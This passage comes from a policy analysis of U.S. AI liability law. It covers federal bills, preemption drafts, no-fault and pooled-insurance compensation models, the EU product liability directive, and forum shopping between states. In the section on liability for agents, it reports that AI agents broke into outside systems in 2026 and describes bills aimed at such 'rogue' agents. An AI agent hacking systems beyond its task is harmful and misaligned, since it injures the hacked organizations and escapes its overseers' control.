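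The bill would make suing at home much more attractive for the Ohio family in the first section. It has no cap on damages, and Ohio's cap probably wouldn't apply to a federal claim. Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, and that period doesn't run while the claimant is a child. The bill also covers harm from before it became law, so the families of people who died in 2025 could use it.

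The bill displaces state law only where the two conflict, and it lets states keep stronger protections, so San Francisco keeps some of its appeal. To prove a defective design under the bill, a claimant normally has to identify a reasonable alternative design. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a California plaintiff can instead show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then justify the design. The bill leaves open whether California's test conflicts with the federal one, as a developer would probably argue, or is a stronger protection, as a family would argue.

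The bill also would not force every case into federal court. Under the bill, claimants "may" sue there, and the Supreme Court presumes that state courts can hear federal claims unless Congress provides otherwise. But a company can remove a case that includes a federal claim to federal court, even from the courts of its own state. So a family that wants a San Francisco jury would leave out the federal claim and sue under state law alone, as families do now.

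The bill also voids any clause in a developer's terms of service that waives a right or "proscribes any forum or procedure" for these claims. That would probably defeat xAI's attempts to send its users to Texas. The bill is less certain to void arbitration clauses. In *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012), the Supreme Court enforced one despite a consumer law that forbade waivers of customers' rights, because that law didn't mention arbitration. The AI LEAD Act doesn't mention arbitration either.

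The bill also sets which company is liable when one builds a model and another uses it. If a solvent developer is in the case, the court must dismiss a business that only licensed the system. If the developer is insolvent or outside the court's reach, the business can be liable in its place. This approach is nearly the opposite of the 1998 law that shielded implant suppliers, and it could lead model developers to turn away risky small firms.

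Sponsors and allies say the bill applies ordinary product law to a new product. In *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the law firm Leake & Andersson notes that 38 states enacted about 100 AI measures in 2025, and calls the bill a safety net of minimal protection. The Senate sent the bill to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and *AI LEAD Act*, on the bill tracker PolicySoup, still lists it there. Unless enacted, it will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

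### Liability for agents

Liability bills became more urgent after AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the main federal hacking law requires intent, and quotes law professor Gabriel Weil as saying that agents could do things that would be crimes for a person and "no one could be liable under current law".

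Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy responded with a bill that would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). News accounts differ on the bill's test for liability. Stanciuc says developers would be liable for failing to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), written before Hawley introduced the bill, describes liability for "reckless" design. The difference is large because recklessness requires that a company ignored a serious danger, not just that it took less care than others would.

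In October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Under strict liability, courts would not have to decide how much testing an agent needs, a question on which they disagree widely. The hacked hospital in the earlier example would still have to prove that the agent caused its losses, and an Ohio court's power over the developer would still be in doubt.

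The Trump administration agrees that liability matters but sees no need for a new law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that creators should be "liable for what they build and generate", and argues that existing law does this better than new rules would. This approach would leave AI liability to fifty versions of existing law. At the Senate hearing that Roll Call covered, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm praised judge-made injury law as flexible enough to adapt to new situations, but still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

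### Bills that would override state law

Most attempts to override state AI law concern regulations written for AI, not the general injury law behind most of the lawsuits, but the two can be hard to separate. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. According to a Senate Commerce Committee analysis, the ban would have blocked wrongful-death and product liability suits, because the Supreme Court has counted damages claims as regulation. Supporters could dispute this, since the text exempted general laws that treated AI like comparable technology. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

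In December 2025, President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't displace state law by order, so the main dispute remains in Congress, where the draft bills differ sharply in how much injury law they would affect.

- The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft from Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would stop states from "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would face national rules on transparency and audits, as Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains. Ordinary negligence law doesn't target AI, so the ChatGPT suits would probably survive.
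- Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would impose a duty of care on developers. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that it overrides some state rules but lets states protect people more, and that its exception for general laws may leave states substantial room.
- Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act is a partial bar on suits. A developer would be immune when a doctor, lawyer or other learned professional relied on its product for a client, provided it published the product's known limitations and didn't act recklessly. PYMNTS describes it as overriding state liability law while leaving states free to regulate design. A patient whom a medical AI system harmed could then normally sue only the doctor.

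A fourth version came from Senate negotiators in September 2026. It combined a duty of care with federal power to block unsafe models, and would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that by the end of the month the talks had stalled and Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills. Many observers expected the House draft to die in committee, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition to it from industry, civil society and labor.

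The November elections changed the outlook somewhat, because Democrats will control both chambers from January and are preparing bills on testing, consumer safeguards and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). They would still need Republican votes to get past a Senate filibuster, and Trump's signature. An earlier attempt at a national product liability law failed in 1996, when President Clinton vetoed a bill that favored defendants. The chance that Congress enacts a general liability law for AI by the end of 2028 is perhaps 15 percent. A narrow law on hacking by AI agents is more likely, at perhaps 30 percent, because it already has sponsors from both parties and the victims include businesses and governments.

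### One court system, fifty laws

Congress could leave state law alone and send every AI injury suit to federal court. The nearest precedent is the Class Action Fairness Act of 2005, whose supporters complained that lawyers were taking nationwide class actions to a few friendly state courts, such as Madison County's. The act opened the federal courts to most of these suits. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, later found that more of the suits were reaching federal court, mainly because lawyers had started filing them there.

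Under the act's exception for local disputes, a federal judge must decline a case if the main defendants and at least two-thirds of the class are citizens of the state where the plaintiff filed it. A class of only Californian ChatGPT users could probably stay in state court in San Francisco.

The Class Action Fairness Act did not unify the law. The Senate rejected an amendment that would have helped classes whose members' claims fall under different states' laws, and under *Klaxon* federal judges must still use the choice-of-law rules of the state where they sit. Differences between state laws often prevent nationwide class actions. In a 2002 case over Firestone tires, the Seventh Circuit rejected a nationwide class partly because the owners' claims fell under the laws of many states. Moving such cases to federal court changed which judges heard them, and sometimes meant that they could not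 proceed as class actions.

Exclusive federal jurisdiction over AI injuries would have a similar effect. It would cut the Ohio family's possible courts from seven to three or four, and end the advantage of suing a California company in its home state's courts. Every case would have the same pleading standard and the same rule on experts, and would need a unanimous jury. The federal panel could also send every case to one MDL judge, which it can't do while the ChatGPT suits are in state court. But the family could still file in San Francisco and argue for California's more generous damages.

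The Constitution also complicates moving these cases to federal court. The Raines and OpenAI are both citizens of California under current rules, so Congress would have to create a federal claim or redefine corporate citizenship to bring their dispute there. Otherwise, Californians suing OpenAI would still have a choice of court that Ohioans would lose.

A federal choice-of-law rule would be a smaller change but would reduce forum shopping more. In 1994 the American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, professors and lawyers, proposed a single national rule for choosing the law in mass injury cases, but Congress never adopted it. A rule that always applied the law of the victim's home state would suit developers better than injured people, since Ohio's cap would apply to Ohioans wherever they sued and they would lose one of their main reasons to sue elsewhere.

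### Paying victims without a trial

#### Vaccines

Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, after lawsuits had helped drive most makers of the whooping cough vaccine out of the business. Someone who believes a vaccine injured them files a claim against the health secretary in the U.S. Court of Federal Claims. An official called a special master decides it without a jury. If the injury is on an official table and began within the listed time, the program presumes the vaccine caused it. Otherwise the claimant has to prove causation, but never has to prove fault.

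The awards, which total more than $5 billion, come from a 75-cent tax on each dose for every disease it prevents. The program covers medical costs and lost earnings, but it pays at most $250,000 for pain and suffering and $250,000 for a death, limits that haven't changed since 1986. A claimant who rejects the result can sue the manufacturer, but the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that the law bars claims over a vaccine's design.

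The federal vaccine compensation program removes nearly every source of venue variance, but it keeps the risk of having a few people decide thousands of claims. More than 5,000 families filed claims that vaccines had caused autism, and the special masters rejected their test cases in 2009 and 2010. The program's table of covered injuries is also open to political influence because the health secretary can change it by regulation. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, said in July 2025 that he would overhaul the program.

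The table works because a vaccination happens on a known date and a listed injury is rare without it. Neither is true of chatbot use and suicide. About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If 100 million of the country's roughly 340 million people used chatbots and died by suicide at the average rate, more than 14,000 users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots did no harm. A table that presumed causation for users would compensate all of their families, which at $500,000 each would cost about $7 billion a year. A fund that investigated each death instead would have to decide whether the chatbot caused it, as a jury would, but faster and for less money.

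The tax also gives a vaccine maker no reward for taking more care than its rivals. That is tolerable because the government tests vaccines before anyone can sell them, but AI models need no comparable approval. A fund could charge each developer according to the harm its own systems caused, but someone would first have to decide which harms those were.

A scheme like this suits sexual images better. An investigator can often establish which tool altered a photograph, and the injury is the image itself. If the company made a fixed payment without proof of carelessness, a teenager in Arkansas would not have to choose between two groups of lawyers and two courts. But some victims would lose the chance of a far larger award.

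#### Nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 deals with rare disasters that could bankrupt the company responsible. A nuclear plant's operator must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised only to consider what else to do. The Supreme Court upheld this limit on liability in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), and Congress renewed the act in 2024 for another 40 years.

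Claims go to the federal court for the district where the accident happened, under that state's law except where it conflicts with the act. For a serious accident, the operators must give up most defenses, so victims don't have to prove negligence, but they still have to prove that radiation made them ill. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, about 2,000 people sued over illnesses, and their claims failed in federal court after the judge excluded much of their expert evidence. The special scheme had settled which court would hear the claims, but the judge's rulings on expert evidence were still as decisive as they were in Zantac.

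Pooled insurance would fit an AI catastrophe better than the vaccine model fits chatbots. The earlier developer is worth $2 billion and has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. If it and nine similar developers pooled everything they had, victims could collect $20 billion instead of $2 billion. The careless developer's own expected loss would still be $20 million, so its incentive to be careful would hardly change. But each of the other nine would also have an expected loss of $20 million because of it, which would give them a reason to monitor it. Reactor operators did something similar after the Three Mile Island accident, when they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants.

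A shared compensation pool would be awkward for AI developers. Rivals would have to show each other how they test their models, and anyone who downloads an open model could cause a disaster without paying in. Possible AI accidents are also harder to list than nuclear ones. Unlike a nuclear accident, which happens at a plant, an AI failure could happen in a hospital network, a bank and a laboratory at once, so there might be no single district where it happened.

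Congress can also create a compensation scheme after a disaster. Eleven days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, it gave victims a choice between a federal fund and a lawsuit. It limited the airlines' liability to their insurance, sent every suit to the federal court in Manhattan, and applied the law of the state where each plane crashed. About 97 percent of the families of the dead chose the fund, which paid about $7 billion of taxpayers' money. If AI developers expect Congress to protect them in a similar way, they have less reason to prevent a disaster.

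### Uniform law without Congress

States could voluntarily adopt the same rules. The American Law Institute began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024, led by New York University law professor Mark Geistfeld. It will produce principles that judges and legislatures may follow or ignore, and the Institute's projects usually take years.

The American Law Institute's record on product liability is mixed. Most states adopted its 1965 rule on strict liability for defective products within about 15 years. Its 1998 revision, which required plaintiffs to identify a reasonable alternative design, was less successful. Some states adopted it, but California kept its own test and Pennsylvania's supreme court declined to follow it in 2014. The institute persuaded courts most easily when they had little law of their own, as is the case with AI today. By the time it finishes its work on AI, appeals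 courts in San Francisco and elsewhere may have adopted their own positions.

The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states, hasn't issued one on injuries from AI. Its 2019 act on automated vehicles covered matters such as registration but not injury claims, and states showed little interest in it. The federal government published a model product liability act in 1979, but only a few states used it. Uniform statutes do best where businesses on both sides of a deal want the same rule, but in injury law one side usually expects to be worse off under a shared rule.

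Campaigners also write model bills, which could make the patchwork more uneven. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has published one that would apply strict liability to frontier developers. The institute compares their work to blasting and storing explosives, and argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside the company. If three states adopted the bill, they would become the best places in the country to sue for plaintiffs who could establish jurisdiction there.

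### Europe's single rule and many courts

The European Union already has one product liability directive, which 27 national court systems apply. Member states must apply a revised version from December 9, 2026. The revised directive treats software as a product and makes companies liable without fault, including for defects that come from updates or from a system's continued learning while they control it. Judges can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect, or its causal link to the harm, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. With a few exceptions, national parliaments can't make these rules stricter or looser.

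The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made claims easier to prove in suits based on fault, such as one against a business that used an AI system carelessly. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so those suits still depend on national law.

Even for defective products, families can generally sue either where the company has its European base or where the harm happened, so a French family could sue OpenAI's Irish company in Ireland or France. The directive leaves the amount of compensation for grief and suffering to national law. German courts typically award a bereaved relative about €10,000, while guidelines that many Italian courts follow allow more than €300,000 for the loss of a child.

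This doesn't cause much forum shopping because the EU, unlike the United States, has a common rule on whose law applies. Whichever court hears the case usually applies the law of the victim's home country if the product was on sale there. A German family that sued in Milan would probably still get damages under German law. Collective claims are easier to move between countries, and the Netherlands has attracted them since a 2020 law let Dutch courts award damages to whole groups of consumers. Harmonized law has made European outcomes more alike in principle, but differences in procedure still give lawyers a reason to choose one country's courts over another's.

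### The case for leaving the states alone

Some people think the patchwork is worth keeping. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a state could serve as a laboratory for the country, and liability research depends on differences between states. Currie and MacLeod could measure the effect of damage caps on childbirth only because some states had them and others didn't. If Congress had imposed one rule in 1980, economists would know much less about whether liability makes anyone safer. A national AI rule adopted now would limit research in the same way, and nobody has yet measured the effect of any AI liability rule.

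But state experiments are hard to evaluate because chatbot companies mostly sell one product nationwide. Ohio's law may have no visible effect in Ohio, and if a developer changes its model for California, the model also changes in the states used for comparison. States also can't experiment safely when a failure could cause a disaster that spreads beyond their borders.

Several courts may also reach a better answer than one. Suppose any one judge, state or national, has a 60 percent chance of deciding correctly how a deception claim applies to ChatGPT. If nine judges decided independently, as they could in the nine states' cases against OpenAI, the majority would be right about 73 percent of the time. The gain shrinks if later judges copy earlier ones. And a majority of state judges doesn't bind the rest, so people in a state that got it wrong would have to wait for their own courts to correct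 the error.

The argument about capture is harder to answer. A single rule gives companies one place to lobby. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million and supports a national framework. If industry wrote that framework, there would be no stricter state law to fall back on. But states can also favor local interests over outsiders. Helland and Tabarrok's work on elected judges suggests that courts may make larger awards against out-of-state companies, and California has billions in tax revenue at stake when it judges its own companies.

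A federal floor addresses the worry about capture better than a ceiling does, because a weak floor does little damage. But a federal floor leaves the most variation in place. The table compares the options as they stood in early December 2026. Its estimates of their prospects are judgments.

| Option | Source of variance it removes | Who gains | Effect on safety incentives | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
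| Federal floor, such as the AI LEAD Act | The weakest state laws | People in states with caps or short deadlines | Stronger, if the floor is high enough to matter | Stuck in committee; new bills likely in 2027 |
| Federal ceiling | The strongest state laws | Developers | Weaker, unless a demanding safety standard comes with it | Poor; drafts have stalled, and most spare general injury law |
| Bar on suits | All of it, within its scope | Developers | Much weaker | Poor for a broad bar; a narrow one for professional tools is possible |
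| Liability for agents' hacking | Uncertainty about intent and, under strict liability, about care | Hacked organizations | Stronger for testing and containment | The likeliest liability law, with sponsors in both parties |
| Exclusive federal jurisdiction | State procedure, judges and juries | Mostly developers | Uncertain; plaintiffs win less often after removal | Little sign of support; one precedent, for class actions |
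| National choice-of-law rule | The chance to gain better law by moving | Developers, and states that want their caps to count | Weaker where home states have caps | No current bill; an earlier proposal failed |
| No-fault fund, as for vaccines | Nearly all, except differences between officials | People with small claims or little proof | Weak, if every developer pays the same rate | Poor for suicides, better for sexual images |
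| Pooled insurance, as for nuclear plants | Which court hears a disaster, and much of the dispute over fault | Disaster victims; developers, if it caps their liability | Mixed; rivals would monitor one another, but a cap reduces the threat | Unlikely before a disaster |
| Uniform state law | Differences in substantive law, where states adopt it | Companies that want predictable rules | Depends on the rule | Years away |
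| Keeping the patchwork | None | Plaintiffs with a choice of court; developers sued in lenient states | Depends on which courts get the cases | The likely outcome through 2028 |
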